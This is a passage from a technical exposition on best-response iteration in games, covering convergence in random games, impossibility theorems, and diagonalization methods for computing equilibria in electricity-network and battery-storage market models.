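which tends to zero as players are added or as at least two players gain strategies. For ten players with ten strategies each, q is a billion and the bound is below 1%. In their simulations, games with the same q had similar success rates even when q was small. Three players with ten strategies each have q = 100, like two players with 100 each, so a fixed rotation should succeed about 17% of the time.

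If the next player to move is drawn at random, returning to an earlier situation need not start a cycle. In the three-player example from the first section, the player who takes no part in the loop would gain by switching strategies at at least one of its four profiles. That player never gets a turn at such a profile in the fixed order, but eventually does in a random order.

*Pure Nash Equilibria and Best-Response Dynamics in Random Games* (Amiet, Collevecchio and colleagues, 2019) gave the first proof that best responding in random order succeeds. It shows that when each player has two strategies, the process almost always reaches a pure equilibrium, if there is one, as the number of players grows. For more strategies, Heinrich and colleagues relied on simulations of 10,000 random games for each combination of players and strategies. With three or more players, the success rate under random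 order quickly settled near 63%. About the same share of these games have a pure equilibrium, so the process found one in almost every game where it existed.

Ties increase the number of equilibria. If two payoffs coincide with probability α, a game with N players who each have two strategies typically has around (1 + α)^N pure equilibria. If each payoff is equally likely to be 1 or −1, α is ½, and a game with 15 players has about 438 pure equilibria on average. Amiet and colleagues prove convergence for positive α below about 0.68, although when α is ½ or more, some equilibria may be unreachable from a given start. Collevecchio, Nguyen and Zhong (*Finding pure Nash equilibria in large random games*, 2024) extend the analysis to a broader class of random processes, again with ties allowed, and prove that these very probably reach an equilibrium before a trap.

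The higher success rate takes more moves. Heinrich and colleagues also tested orders between the two extremes by adding random extra turns to a rotation and repeating the resulting sequence. In three-player games, longer sequences found an equilibrium more often, but successful runs took more moves on average. In large games, the search can take too long to be practical. In a random game with n players and q strategies each, a best-response move lands on an equilibrium with a probability of roughly 1/q^(n−1), so ten players with ten strategies each would need roughly a billion moves.

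### Connected games

More recent work uses the shape of the best-response graph to explain why random order succeeds. A game is acyclic if its graph has no cycles, and weakly acyclic if every profile has a path to some pure equilibrium. It is connected if it has a pure equilibrium and every non-equilibrium profile has a path to every pure equilibrium. Connected games may contain cycles, but a run can always leave them.

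Johnston, Savery and colleagues (2026), in *Game connectivity and adaptive dynamics in many-action games*, calculate how common connected games are among games without ties that have a pure equilibrium, when each player has many strategies. As the number of strategies grows, the share that is not connected approaches 1 for two players, 0.0132 for three and 0.00002 for four. This share approaches 0 as the number of players grows, however many strategies they have. This last result builds on Johnston, Savery and colleagues (2023), in *Game Connectivity and Adaptive Dynamics*, which covered games with many players and relatively few strategies.

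These fractions come from tracing moves backward from an equilibrium. A line is a set of profiles that differ only in one player's strategy. An equilibrium is the best response on every line through it, so every other profile on those lines has a move to it. The equilibrium can be reached from further away only if some of those profiles are the best response on another line. With n players and many strategies, each line that leads to the equilibrium has on average n − 1 further lines leading to it.

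Each line therefore branches into n − 1 new lines on average. With two players the average is one, and the branching is certain to stop, so only a small part of the game leads to any given equilibrium. With three players the average is two, and the branching from a line stops with probability 0.20. An equilibrium is hard to reach only if the branching stops on all three of its lines, which has a probability of about 0.8%. Since a game can have several equilibria, the share of games with at least one that is hard to reach is higher, at 1.32%.

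A game doesn't have to be connected for the iteration to succeed, because one accessible equilibrium is enough. The formulas imply that, among three-player games with at least one equilibrium, only about 0.5% have equilibria that are all hard to reach. Heinrich and colleagues had conjectured that random order succeeds almost surely in large games with more than two players, but this calculation puts the limiting success rate for three players at about 99.5%.

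Suppose that in each period every player has some fixed chance of switching to a best response and otherwise repeats their last strategy. Johnston and colleagues conclude that this simple rule leads to a pure equilibrium with probability 1 in every weakly acyclic game, and so in almost every random game with many players that has a pure equilibrium.

### What no rule can guarantee

No such rule works in every game. The best-known results of this kind concern uncoupled rules, such as best responding, in which a player's adjustment may depend on their own payoffs and on everyone's strategies, but not on the other players' payoffs.

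In *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* (2003), Hart and Mas-Colell consider players who adjust their strategies smoothly and without randomness in continuous time. They prove that no uncoupled rule of this type converges to equilibrium, meaning a stable rest point, in every game, even if we consider only games with a single equilibrium. One of their examples has three players with two strategies each, and each player wants to mismatch the next. In the only equilibrium, everyone plays each strategy with probability ½.

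A small change to player 3's payoffs can move player 1's equilibrium probability to 0.51 and leave the other two at ½. Player 1 must stand still at this new equilibrium and, because player 1's own payoffs have not changed, must also stand still at that point in the original game. Near the original equilibrium, then, player 1's speed of adjustment does not depend on player 1's own probability, and the same holds for the other two players. The matrix that describes the motion near the equilibrium therefore has zeros on its diagonal, so its eigenvalues add up to zero. They cannot all have negative real parts, so the equilibrium is not stable in the required sense.

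Hart and Mas-Colell (2006), in *Stochastic uncoupled dynamics and Nash equilibrium*, let players move in discrete periods and randomize. They prove that an uncoupled rule that stays the same over time and uses only the last period's profile cannot guarantee convergence to a pure equilibrium in every game that has one. To guarantee convergence, such a rule would have to keep a player who is best responding at the same action, because the current profile is the only pure equilibrium of some other game with the same payoffs for that player.

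In their three-player example, each player chooses α, β or γ, and the only pure equilibrium is for everyone to play γ. When nobody plays γ, each player wants to differ from the player before them. From (α, β, α), players 2 and 3 are best responding, so only player 1 may move. Whatever player 1 does, again only one player may move, and two players are never on γ at once, so play cannot reach the equilibrium, even though it would give each player a payoff of 6, more than they get in any other profile.

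With two periods of memory instead of one, players can reach a pure equilibrium and stay there with probability 1 in every game that has one. Under Hart and Mas-Colell's rule, a player repeats their strategy if the last two profiles were identical and the strategy is a best response. Otherwise, they choose among all their strategies at random. This is a random search with a stopping test, and it can take very long in a large game. In two-player games without tied best responses, a similar random search works with one period of memory, so the impossibility result does not apply to them.

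A modeller's program knows everyone's payoffs, so it does not have to be uncoupled. Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2023), in *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics*, drop that condition and consider any deterministic rule that moves mixed-strategy profiles continuously and never leaves an equilibrium. Such a rule counts as convergent only if some continuous function falls along every path outside the equilibria and is constant on each connected set of equilibria. They give a game with two players and three strategies each for which no such rule is convergent. The game's equilibria form a closed loop. A convergent rule would have to draw the whole space of mixed profiles toward the loop, which is topologically impossible because the loop has a hole and the space does not.

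The definition is stricter than requiring every run to end at an equilibrium. For example, a rule could move every profile straight toward one chosen equilibrium, slowing to a halt at any equilibrium on the way. Every run would then end at an equilibrium, even in this game, but the rule would not meet the definition. The same rule does meet it in nondegenerate games, whose equilibria are isolated points. However, the modeller must know an equilibrium before using the rule, and finding one is a PPAD-complete problem for two players. *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* (2026) conjectures that if every game had a convergent rule that was easy to compute, all problems in PPAD would have fast algorithms. Most researchers doubt that such algorithms exist.

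Accepting approximate equilibria does not always help. For payoffs between 0 and 1, Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2022), in *Nash, Conley, and Computation*, find games in which no rule converges even to profiles where each player could gain at most about 0.09 by switching strategies. The result still holds after small changes to these games' payoffs. It assumes that the rule stays put at every approximate equilibrium, and neither this result nor the one for exact equilibria applies to rules that randomize.

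### Are random games like the games people model?

The success rates for random games are averages over many games, few of which anyone would build. In a random game, a firm's profit from producing 50 units is independent of its profit from producing 51. Among games with a pure equilibrium, the share that are acyclic tends to zero as games grow, so a large random game will almost never resemble the drivers' game. The 17% success rate for two players with 100 strategies doesn't predict the success rate for two firms choosing output, because their iteration always stops.

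How often best responding finds an equilibrium also depends on how the players' payoffs are related. Karelas and colleagues compare several types of random two-player games in which each player has m strategies. They count loops in the graph of single strategies from the first section, where an equilibrium is a loop of two arrows.

| Payoffs | Expected number of pure equilibria | Expected number of loops, including equilibria | Length of the longest loop |
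|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1 | about ½ ln m | on the order of √m |
| Symmetric (swapping the players' strategies swaps their payoffs) | 2 − 1/m | about ¾ ln m | on the order of √m |
| Zero-sum | close to 0 | about ½ ln m | on the order of √m |
| Common interest (identical payoffs) | about m/2 | about m/2 | 2 |

Every run of best responding ends in a loop, and random games have few loops unless the players have identical payoffs. With independent payoffs and a million strategies per player, a game has only about seven loops, and on average only one is an equilibrium. Pure equilibria are very rare in zero-sum games with many strategies. With ten strategies per player, the expected number is about 1 in 9,200. When the players have identical payoffs, every loop is an equilibrium, so best responding always reaches one, usually within a few moves. Even with a million strategies per player,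 the longest path in the best-response graph has only about ten arrows.

*Best-Response dynamics in two-person random games with correlated payoffs* (Mimun, Quattropani and Scarsini, 2022) studies games that range from independent payoffs to common interest. At each profile, the second player's payoff equals the first player's with probability p and is an independent draw otherwise. For any positive p, the probability that best responding reaches a pure equilibrium approaches 1 as the number of strategies grows, whereas at p = 0 it approaches zero. The low success rate for two players therefore depends on payoffs being fully independent, although a small p may make little difference unless the game is very large.

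In many models the players' interests partly conflict. When one plant in the pay-as-bid auction undercuts a rival's bid of 10 with a bid of 9, it gains 40 and the rival loses 100. Negative correlation of this kind makes pure equilibria rarer in random games too. If the payoffs at each profile are normally distributed and negatively correlated between players, the probability of a pure equilibrium tends to zero as the game grows. With a positive correlation, the number of pure equilibria grows without limit. Pangallo, Heinrich and Farmer simulated five learning rules in two-player games ranging from zero-sum to common interest, and found that a game's best-response cycles predicted whether the rules would converge.

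Bichler and colleagues computed equilibria of auctions by restricting bids to a grid and running a learning algorithm that uses the whole history of play. The algorithm consistently reached an equilibrium, although no theorem guaranteed that it would. Johnston and colleagues suggest that connectedness may be part of the reason, since large random games with a pure equilibrium are usually connected. But that result may not apply to these auctions, because their payoffs follow from bidding rules rather than independent draws.

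## Diagonalization in models of electricity networks

The two power plants in the earlier auction sold into a single market, but most plants sell through a network of lines with limited capacity, and a full line can split the market into areas with different prices. Modellers who compute equilibria for such networks often use best-response iteration, which they call diagonalization. In most of their models a firm may bid any number within a range, so the game is not finite, and a run that fails to converge need not return exactly to an earlier profile. Each step is also harder than in the earlier games, because a firm must predict how the market will clear before it can calculate its profit.

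### From bids to an MPEC

These models have two levels. Firms first submit bids. A system operator, which runs the grid, then chooses the cheapest schedule according to the bids, while balancing supply with demand and keeping the flow on every line within its limit. Each location on the network, called a node, has its own price.

A small example comes from Hu and Ralph, in *Using EPECs to model bilevel games in restructured electricity markets*. A generator and a consumer sit at opposite ends of a line that can carry 1 unit. Producing q units costs the generator q + q², and consuming q units is worth 10q − q² to the consumer. The generator may report any number a in place of the 1 in its cost, and the consumer may report any number c in place of the 10. The operator takes the reports at face value and chooses q to maximize (cq − q²) − (aq + q²). If they trade at all, the best q satisfies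 these conditions:

c − 2q = a + 2q + μ, with q ≤ 1, μ ≥ 0 and μ × (1 − q) = 0.

The generator receives a + 2q per unit, the consumer pays c − 2q, and μ is the difference between the two prices. The last equation, a complementarity condition, requires at least one of its two factors to be zero, so the prices can differ only if the line is full.

Because the operator's problem is convex, any q that satisfies the clearing conditions is optimal, so the generator can replace the operator's problem with those conditions. It chooses a, q and μ together to maximize its profit, (a + 2q)q − (q + q²), subject to the clearing conditions. This is a mathematical program with equilibrium constraints, or MPEC. The consumer faces another MPEC with the same constraints and its own objective. The two MPECs form a game called an equilibrium problem with equilibrium constraints, or EPEC.

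Larger networks add a price condition for each node and complementarity conditions for each line and each plant that might stand idle. Modellers usually approximate the flows as linear, so each unit of output adds a fixed amount to the flow on each line. The complementarity conditions make an MPEC difficult because they divide a firm's options into separate pieces, one for each combination of full lines and idle plants. Each piece may contain its own local optimum.

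### The algorithm

Diagonalization solves the MPECs one firm at a time. In the sequential form that Hu and Ralph use, it runs as follows:

1. Choose a starting bid for each firm, an order of play, a tolerance ε and a maximum number of rounds K.
2. Hold the other firms' bids fixed and pass the first firm's MPEC to an optimization solver. Replace the firm's bid with the one the solver returns.
3. Do the same for each of the other firms in turn, always using the newest bids.
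4. Compare each firm's bid with its bid one round earlier. If every change is smaller than ε, stop and report the bids.
5. If K rounds have passed, stop and report that the method found no equilibrium. Otherwise begin another round.

In the simultaneous form, a computer can solve the MPECs in parallel, but Hu and Ralph cite numerical comparisons by Che-Lin Su that favour the sequential form.

The test in step 4 proves less than the stopping test for finite games because it measures how far the bids moved rather than how much a firm could gain by changing its bid.

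### Where the method came from

Hu and Ralph trace diagonalization to PIES, an energy model that the US government built in the 1970s. Ahn and Hogan (1982), in *On Convergence of the PIES Algorithm for Computing Equilibria*, explain that the model needed an iterative method because demand for one fuel depended on the prices of the others, which could prevent modellers from finding the equilibrium by solving a single optimization problem. Holding the other fuels' prices fixed during each step removes this difficulty. Demand for each fuel then responds only to its own price, so the matrix of price responses is diagonal, which gives the method its name. Michael Florian and Heinz Spiess analysed diagonalization algorithms for traffic networks, also in 1982.

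Later models applied the method to firms rather than fuels. Cardell, Hitt and Hogan (1997), in *Market power and strategic interaction in electricity networks*, modelled firms that choose output on a network with limited line capacity. They showed that a firm may exercise market power by producing more, because its extra output can fill a line and block a larger amount of competing power. Berry, Hobbs and colleagues (1999), in *Understanding how market power can arise in network competition*, studied the bidding game that Hu and Ralph later took as their starting point. Hobbs, Metzler and Pang (2000), in *Strategic gaming analysis for electric power systems*, formulated each generating firm's choice of bids as an MPEC. Dalvi, Biagioni and colleagues (2024), in *Generation Expansion Equilibria with Predictive Dispatch Model*, called diagonalization the most common strategy for solving an EPEC.

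### When a pure equilibrium exists

In the general model, each participant has a true cost or benefit with a linear and a quadratic coefficient (both 1 for the generator above). Hu and Ralph focus on games where participants bid only the linear coefficient. They show that the operator's schedule is then unique and changes linearly with each bid, except for kinks where a transmission line reaches capacity or a participant enters or leaves the market. A generator never sells more by raising its bid.

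A pure equilibrium exists if each participant's profit has a single peak across the bids it can make without losing money. For generators, this holds if sales fall at least as fast above each profitable kink as below it. Hu and Ralph verify this condition, and the corresponding one for consumers, in three settings. In the first, no line ever fills and everyone always trades. In the second, no line can fill and the consumers are identical and bid truthfully, but expensive generators may drop out. In the third, the consumers are again identical and truthful, and there are just two nodes, joined by one line that may fill. New Zealand's market roughly resembles this third setting, because a single link connects the country's two main islands.

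In the example with one generator and one consumer, an equilibrium exists whatever the line's capacity. Without a limit, the two bid a = 3.25 and c = 7.75 and trade 1.125 units. With the limit of 1, every pair of bids with c between 7 and 8 and a = c − 4 is an equilibrium. In all of these equilibria the line is exactly full and μ is zero, so both sides face the same price, which can be anything from 5 to 6. *Modeling and Computing Two-settlement Oligopolistic Equilibrium in a Congested Electricity Network* (Yao, Adler and Oren, 2006) describes such equilibria as degenerate, because firms only just fill the line to avoid a congestion charge.

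Which price diagonalization finds depends on the order of play. Suppose both start from their true values, a = 1 and c = 10. If the generator moves first, the bids run

(1, 10), (6, 10), (6, 8.67), (4.67, 8.67), (4.67, 8.22),

and approach (4, 8), where the price is 6. If the consumer moves first, they run

(1, 10), (1, 5), (2.33, 5), (2.33, 6.33), (2.78, 6.33),

and approach (3, 7), where the price is 5. At a price of 6, the generator gains 4 from the trade and the consumer gains 3. At a price of 5, these gains are reversed. A modeller who ran only one order would see a clean convergence and might take the split for a feature of the market.

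### A full line that removes the equilibrium

With three nodes, a line limit can leave the game with no pure equilibrium. In another example from Hu and Ralph, generators A and B each have their own node and supply a consumer at a third. The consumer reports its true benefit. Producing q units costs A 2q + 0.1q² and costs B q + 0.1q². A bids x in place of the 2, and B bids y in place of the 1. If no line has a limit, the equilibrium is x = 2.23 and y = 1.48. B then produces 3.75 units more than A, and a quarter of this difference, about 0.94, flows along the line between the two generators.

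Now suppose this line can carry only 0.9. It fills when x exceeds y by 0.72, and A's sales are

- 10 − 3.75x + 1.25y while the line has room,
- 8.2 − 1.25x − 1.25y once B's cheaper power has filled it.

While the line has room, the operator buys more from B when A raises its bid. Once the line is full, B may produce at most 3.6 units more than A, so the operator can no longer replace A's output with B's and must cut both equally. For the same increase in its bid, A then loses only a third as many sales. This violates the condition on kinks, and A's profit can have two peaks.

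For example, if B bids 1.6, A earns 2.16 by bidding 2.24, which leaves room on the line, and 3.13 by bidding 3.27, which fills it. Which of these two profit peaks is higher depends on B's bid, y. When y is below about 1.90, A does better to fill the line, bidding at least 3.14. As y passes 1.90, A's best response drops suddenly to 2.26.

If A's bid x is between 2.2 and 3.64, B's best response is x − 0.72, which keeps the line exactly full. For higher x, B bids 2.92. No pair of bids is a Nash equilibrium. If B's bid y is below 1.90, A bids at least 3.14, and B responds with at least 2.42. If y is above 1.90, A bids at most 2.92, and B's best response is lower than y. At y = 1.90, A has two best bids, and B's best responses to them are 1.54 and 2.42, neither of which equals 1.90.

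Diagonalization on this game never settles. From the true costs, with A moving first, the pairs (x, y) run

(2, 1), (3.53, 1), (3.53, 2.81), (2.32, 2.81), (2.32, 1.60), (3.27, 1.60),

and soon approach a cycle in which x alternates between 3.28 and 2.30 and y between 2.56 and 1.58. The pattern resembles the bidding cycle between the two plants with limited capacity, but here neither plant reaches a capacity limit and the cause is the line.

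Hu and Ralph point out that a mixed equilibrium always exists in these games, because profits vary continuously with the bids and each bid lies in a closed, bounded range. In this example, B always bids 1.90, while A bids 2.26 with probability 0.61 and 3.14 with probability 0.39. Both bids earn A about 2.53, and A's probabilities make 1.90 the best bid for B.

Some modellers avoid the jumps by changing what firms anticipate. In the short-term market that Yao and colleagues model, firms treat congestion charges as given when they choose output, instead of predicting how their output will affect the charges. Firms therefore don't solve MPECs in that market, although they still do when they sign contracts in advance. The assumption can make predicted prices too low. If the line between two firms had no capacity, each would be a monopolist at its own node, but the model would still predict the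 lower prices of two competing firms.

### Diagonalization against solving everything at once

A modeller can also write down the optimality conditions of all the firms' MPECs and solve them together, instead of solving one firm's problem at a time. When a firm's conditions hold, no small change in its bid raises its profit, to a first approximation. Hu and Ralph call a profile that satisfies the conditions for every firm a Nash stationary point. They call a profile a local Nash equilibrium if each firm's bid is at least as profitable as any nearby bid. Neither property rules out a profitable switch to a distant bid.

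They compared the approaches on 30 randomly generated cost profiles for a three-node network. Two identical generators shared one node, another generator had the second node, and a truthful consumer had the third. The line between the generators' nodes could carry 5 units and the other lines 800, and in around 25 of the 30 games the 5-unit line was full at the solution. Firms could bid the linear coefficient, the quadratic coefficient or both, so the 30 profiles gave 90 games.

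Diagonalization started from the true costs, with a tolerance of 0.00001 and a cap of 400 rounds. It solved each MPEC with SNOPT, a general solver for smooth nonlinear problems. A variant with regularization called SNOPT six times for each firm, on easier problems, instead of once. The joint approach used PATH, a solver for complementarity conditions. Hu and Ralph checked a diagonalization result by starting PATH from it and testing whether PATH stopped within 0.001 of the same point.

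| Coefficients bid | Method | Converged (of 30) | Confirmed stationary | Average rounds | Average CPU seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Joint | 27 | 27 | | 0.37 |
| Linear | Diagonalization | 30 | 28 | 8 | 1.27 |
| Linear | With regularization | 30 | 30 | 8 | 8.02 |
| Quadratic | Joint | 26 | 26 | | 0.75 |
| Quadratic | Diagonalization | 30 | 30 | 27 | 4.69 |
| Quadratic | With regularization | 30 | 30 | 26 | 26.82 |
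| Both | Joint | 27 | 27 | | 0.14 |
| Both | Diagonalization | 27 | 0 | 27 | 5.86 |
| Both | With regularization | 29 | 0 | 20 | 21.38 |

When firms bid one coefficient, diagonalization was slightly more reliable than the joint approach but took three to six times as long. When they bid both coefficients, diagonalization still converged in 27 of the 30 games, but none of the results passed the check. Every solution PATH found passed a further test for local equilibrium.

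Ties between bids are probably part of the explanation. A generator that wants to sell 10 units at a price of 5 can bid a linear coefficient of 3 with a quadratic coefficient of 0.1, or a linear coefficient of 1 with a quadratic coefficient of 0.2. Its profit is the same either way, but its rivals face different conditions and may respond differently. Hu and Ralph believe that these games have equilibria that are not isolated. If so, PATH may move from a diagonalization result to another equilibrium more than 0.001 away. The results may also be local equilibria at which the optimality conditions fail for technical reasons. Hu and Ralph leave the question open, so the zeros leave the results unconfirmed but don't show that they are wrong.

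### Local and global best responses

SNOPT and similar solvers improve a bid step by step until no small change helps. In the three-node example, with B bidding 1.6, a solver that starts from A's true cost of 2 can climb to the lower peak at 2.24 and stop there, although A could earn almost 50% more by bidding 3.27. If every best-response step returns only a local optimum, the run may converge to a profile where some firm could earn more by changing its bid. Hu and Ralph argue that such a profile can still be meaningful, because real firms may make only small adjustments to their bids or may be unable to find the best one. A modeller who relies on this argument should state that it assumes different behaviour from Nash equilibrium.

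Another option is to solve each MPEC globally. A complementarity condition requires one of two quantities to be zero, and a binary variable can record which. If the rest of the problem is linear, the MPEC becomes a mixed-integer linear program, for which solvers can prove that no better bid exists. Revenue is not linear, because it is a price times a quantity, but in many models the clearing conditions let the modeller replace it with a linear expression. *Strategic Bidding and Equilibria in Coupled Gas and Electricity Markets* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2016) uses this substitution in a model where gas prices affect the cost of electricity and electricity prices affect the cost of making gas. Its diagonalization has two loops. The inner loop finds an equilibrium among the producers in one market while the other market's results stay fixed, and the outer loop passes the results between the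 markets.

Exact solutions take more computation as the model grows. Dalvi and colleagues study companies that decide how much generating capacity to build. In their preliminary tests, the mixed-integer version slowed down significantly with four or more investors, five or more technologies and 60 or more time periods. For a larger case with 8,760 hourly periods, they trained a machine-learning model on 10,000 simulated power systems to predict revenues. They then used an evolutionary algorithm to search for each company's best investment. This search doesn't guarantee a global optimum, so they repeated it from several random starting points.

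In the resulting run, total capacity levelled off, but the companies' individual investments kept changing slightly in every round. Dalvi and colleagues attribute this to small prediction errors and the existence of many equilibria. A smaller case shows how having many equilibria can affect the result. Three companies with the same costs and limits start from zero capacity and move in numerical order. With exact steps, diagonalization ends with 518, 600 and 303 megawatts. The total of 1,421 equals the lowest demand in any of the 12 hours modelled, which keeps supply short, and prices high, in the other 11. This gives an economic reason for the total, but its division among the identical companies depends on the order of play and the starting point.

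### Damping

If a run overshoots, the modeller can move each bid only part of the way to the best response:

new bid = (1 − θ) × old bid + θ × best response, with θ between 0 and 1.

This is damping, also called relaxation. *On relaxation algorithms in computation of noncooperative equilibria* (Uryas´ev and Rubinstein, 1994) studies its convergence. Berridge and Krawczyk also consider how to choose the best step size as the algorithm runs.

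Damping works well in the output game from the earlier section, where three firms that updated simultaneously alternated between 0 and 6 forever. With θ = ½, each firm moves from 0 halfway to its best response of 6 and reaches the equilibrium output of 3 in one step. For n firms, damping changes the factor that multiplies the error in total output each round from −(n − 1)/2 to 1 − θ(n + 1)/2. As long as outputs stay positive, the run converges if θ is below 4/(n + 1), which is about 0.36 for ten firms.

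Damping cannot create an equilibrium where none exists, but it can make the bids appear to converge to one. In the three-node example, if θ shrinks slowly toward zero, the bids settle near x = 2.62 and y = 1.90. A's best response there keeps jumping between 2.26 and 3.14, the two peaks of A's profit, and the damped bid settles in the valley between them. A earns 2.23 there and could earn 2.53 by moving to either peak. The bids barely change from one round to the next, so they pass the usual stopping test. The test for a damped run should therefore compare each bid with the full best response or, better, compare the profits from the two.

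### Two kinds of regularization

Modellers use "regularization" for two changes to the algorithm. The one in Hu and Ralph's tests makes each MPEC easier to solve by replacing a condition such as μ × (1 − q) = 0 with μ × (1 − q) ≤ ρ, where ρ is a small positive number. The solver starts with ρ = 0.001, and each later call divides ρ by ten and starts from the previous answer. Hu and Ralph's theorem assumes, rather than proves, that the bids converge as ρ shrinks. It shows that the limit is then a Nash stationary point, provided that several technical conditions hold and all the firms predict the same market outcome.

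The other kind changes the firm's objective. Each firm maximizes its profit minus τ times the squared change in its strategy, where τ is positive. The penalty discourages large moves, as damping does, and makes the firm choose the closest to its current strategy among equally profitable ones. It therefore serves the same purpose as the stay-put rule for finite games.

For this version, a potential function can be used to prove convergence. In a generalized potential game, one player's choices may restrict what the others can choose, as when firms share a line, but a single function still rises whenever a player gains by changing its own choice. Francisco Facchinei, Veronica Piccialli and Marco Sciandrone published convergence results for regularized sequential updating in such games in 2011.

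*Nonconvex Game and Multi Agent Reinforcement Learning for Zonal Ancillary Markets* (Morri, Le Cadre and colleagues, 2025) applies this theory to the German and Austrian markets for reserve power, which keeps the grid in balance. Eight producers bid prices and quantities, and an operator minimizes the cost of meeting demand in both countries. Replacing the operator's problem with its optimality conditions makes each producer's revenue depend only on its own variables, and the producers then affect one another only through the shared constraints. The sum of their revenues is therefore a potential.

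The guarantee is weaker in practice because the producers' problems are not convex, and MINOS, the solver that Morri and colleagues use, can stop at a local optimum. The potential also depends on the game's setup, in which each producer works with its own copy of the operator's prices. Morri and colleagues observe that producers can then bid very high prices without repercussions. On data from January to August 2024, the iteration took about 8 hours, while maximizing the potential directly took about 10 minutes. The two methods also gave different outcomes, with profits much more evenly divided among the German producers under best-response iteration.

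### Checking each candidate for profitable deviations

In *A Diagonalization and Implicit Programming Approach to the Numerical Solution of EPECs*, Gfrerer, Outrata and colleagues treat the operator's response as a function of the bids. This removes the complementarity conditions from each firm's problem but leaves kinks in its profit function, so they solve each diagonalization step with methods designed for such functions. They also prove convergence results and test the method on electricity market models.

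Other modellers use best responses mainly to check a result. Brotcorne, Guillot and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Pricing in Electricity Markets with Pollution Constraints*, solve all the firms' optimality conditions jointly from a grid of starting bids. A solution to these conditions need not be an equilibrium, so they then take each firm in turn, hold the other firms' bids fixed, and search for a better bid. They accept the candidate only if no firm can gain more than a small tolerance. The same check would work on the final profile of a diagonalization run, and it would reject the damped result in the three-node example.

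In networks with two nodes, the search by Brotcorne and colleagues found an equilibrium in about two seconds on average. In a three-node network based on Chile's, with nine bids to choose, an average of only 32% of the 512 starting points led to any solution of the joint conditions. Successful searches tried 78 starting points on average and took more than four minutes to find an equilibrium that passed the check. Brotcorne and colleagues also found PATH inadequate for their model and used another solver, KNITRO, so PATH's good performance in Hu and Ralph's tests does not carry over to every market.

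A candidate equilibrium may pass this check even when a firm has a better bid far from its current one, because KNITRO is normally a local solver too. Restarting the search from several distant bids reduces this risk, and solving each firm's problem globally removes it.

A failed search is harder to interpret, because the solver may have missed an equilibrium. For some pollution limits, Brotcorne and colleagues found none even with a finer grid of starting points, and they could not tell whether one existed. In the three-node example, plotting the two response functions answers that question, but such a plot is impossible with nine bids.

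## Storage operators in Denmark: what a finite strategy grid does in practice

A modeller can make an electricity-market game finite by letting firms choose only from a grid of quantities. Abate, Hassi and colleagues (2025) do this for battery operators in western Denmark in *Bidding strategies for energy storage players in 100% renewable electricity market*. When they first posted the study in September 2025, they claimed that the finite grid ensures an equilibrium, but they dropped that claim in a later revision.

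### A day of charging and discharging

The model covers the 24 hours of a representative winter or summer day in 2030. Wind and solar farms supply all the power and bid it at a price of zero, and batteries are the only flexible plants. In each hour, an operator either stays idle or charges or discharges at one of N power levels, equally spaced up to its maximum. Each battery starts the day half full, loses some energy when it charges, and must end the day close to half full.

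Bids from the Nord Pool exchange give each hour a demand curve made of steps. The price is the height of the step where the curve meets total supply, which is renewable output plus discharging minus charging. An operator that sells d and buys c at a price λ, with an operating cost of k per megawatt-hour (MWh), earns

d × (λ − k) − c × (λ + k).

An operator that knows its rivals' schedules can find its best response by solving a mixed-integer linear program. One binary variable for each level and hour indicates whether the operator uses that level, and another for each demand step indicates whether that step sets the price. Revenue depends on products of these variables, but the linear conditions w ≤ z, w ≤ u and w ≥ z + u − 1 can replace a product w of two binary variables z and u. This formulation needs large constants to link total supply to the right price step. The constants proved hard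 to tune, so Abate and colleagues ran their simulations with an alternative formulation that has fewer binary variables. With either formulation, a solver can prove that no better schedule exists.

In both versions of the study, the printed objective for the alternative formulation is the revenue of the whole market minus the operator's own operating costs, instead of the operator's profit. Suppose wind farms sell 100 MWh at €20, and 1 MWh from a battery lowers the price to €19. The operator receives €19, but market revenue falls from €2,000 to €1,919. If the operators maximized the printed objective, the game would have an exact potential, market revenue minus all the operators' costs, and sequential updating would have to stop. But the operators would have no reason to compete. Since the reported prices fall as operators are added, the program probably used the actual profit.

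### How many schedules there are

With 2N + 1 options in each of 24 hours, an operator has up to (2N + 1)²⁴ schedules.

| Levels N | Schedules for one operator | Profiles for two operators |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.8 × 10¹¹ | 8.0 × 10²² |
| 2 | 6.0 × 10¹⁶ | 3.6 × 10³³ |
| 5 | 9.8 × 10²⁴ | 9.7 × 10⁴⁹ |
| 10 | 5.4 × 10³¹ | 2.9 × 10⁶³ |

The strategy grid for the Danish storage operators has at least five levels. In the winter results for two operators, the larger one charges at up to 1,136 megawatts and discharges at up to 454.4, a ratio of 5 to 2. A computer checking a billion schedules per second would need about 300 million years to check all the schedules of one operator with five levels.

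Battery limits rule out many schedules but leave far too many to check one by one. With one level and a battery that loses no energy, about 28 billion of the 282 billion schedules return the battery to its starting charge, and the battery's capacity excludes some of these. The mixed-integer solver can discard whole groups of schedules at once, so it does not have to check each one.

With 10⁵⁰ profiles, the counting argument for finite games gives no useful limit on the number of rounds, but the revision reports that every scenario converged within 21 iterations. In a random two-player game with only 10¹⁶ strategies per player, a typical run would last on the order of 100 million moves before repeating, so the storage game must have a good deal of structure.

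Part of that structure may come from demand. If the price in each hour fell in a straight line as supply rose, the storage game would have an exact potential. It would be the sum of the output game's potentials for each hour, with charging counted as negative output, minus operating costs. The battery limits would not change this, because each one restricts a single operator. Sequential updating would then always stop, on any grid. The Danish demand curves have steps, so this guarantee does not apply, although a curve with many small steps may be close to a straight line.

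### What the finite grid guarantees

The first version of the study says that a finite number of strategies "ensures the existence of at least one Nash equilibrium". Nash's theorem guarantees this for mixed equilibria, in which an operator might choose at random among several schedules for the whole day. But the algorithm looks for a pure equilibrium, with a single schedule for each operator, and a finite game need not have one. The revision says only that finiteness "makes cycling easy to detect", which is correct because a run that never settles on a finite grid must return exactly to an earlier profile.

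A small storage game shows the difference. Operators A and B charge at midday, when surplus wind and solar power keeps the price at zero, and sell the same amount in the evening. A can sell 2 or 4 MWh and B can sell 1 or 2, or either can stay idle. A has no operating costs. B pays €5 for each MWh it charges and €5 for each MWh it discharges, so €10 for each MWh it sells. The evening price is €25 if total sales are at most 3 MWh, €18 if they are at most 4, €12 if they are at most 5 and €10 if they are at most 6. The profits in euros, with A's first, are:

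| | B sells 1 | B sells 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A sells 2 | 50, 15 | 36, 16 |
| A sells 4 | 48, 2 | 40, 0 |

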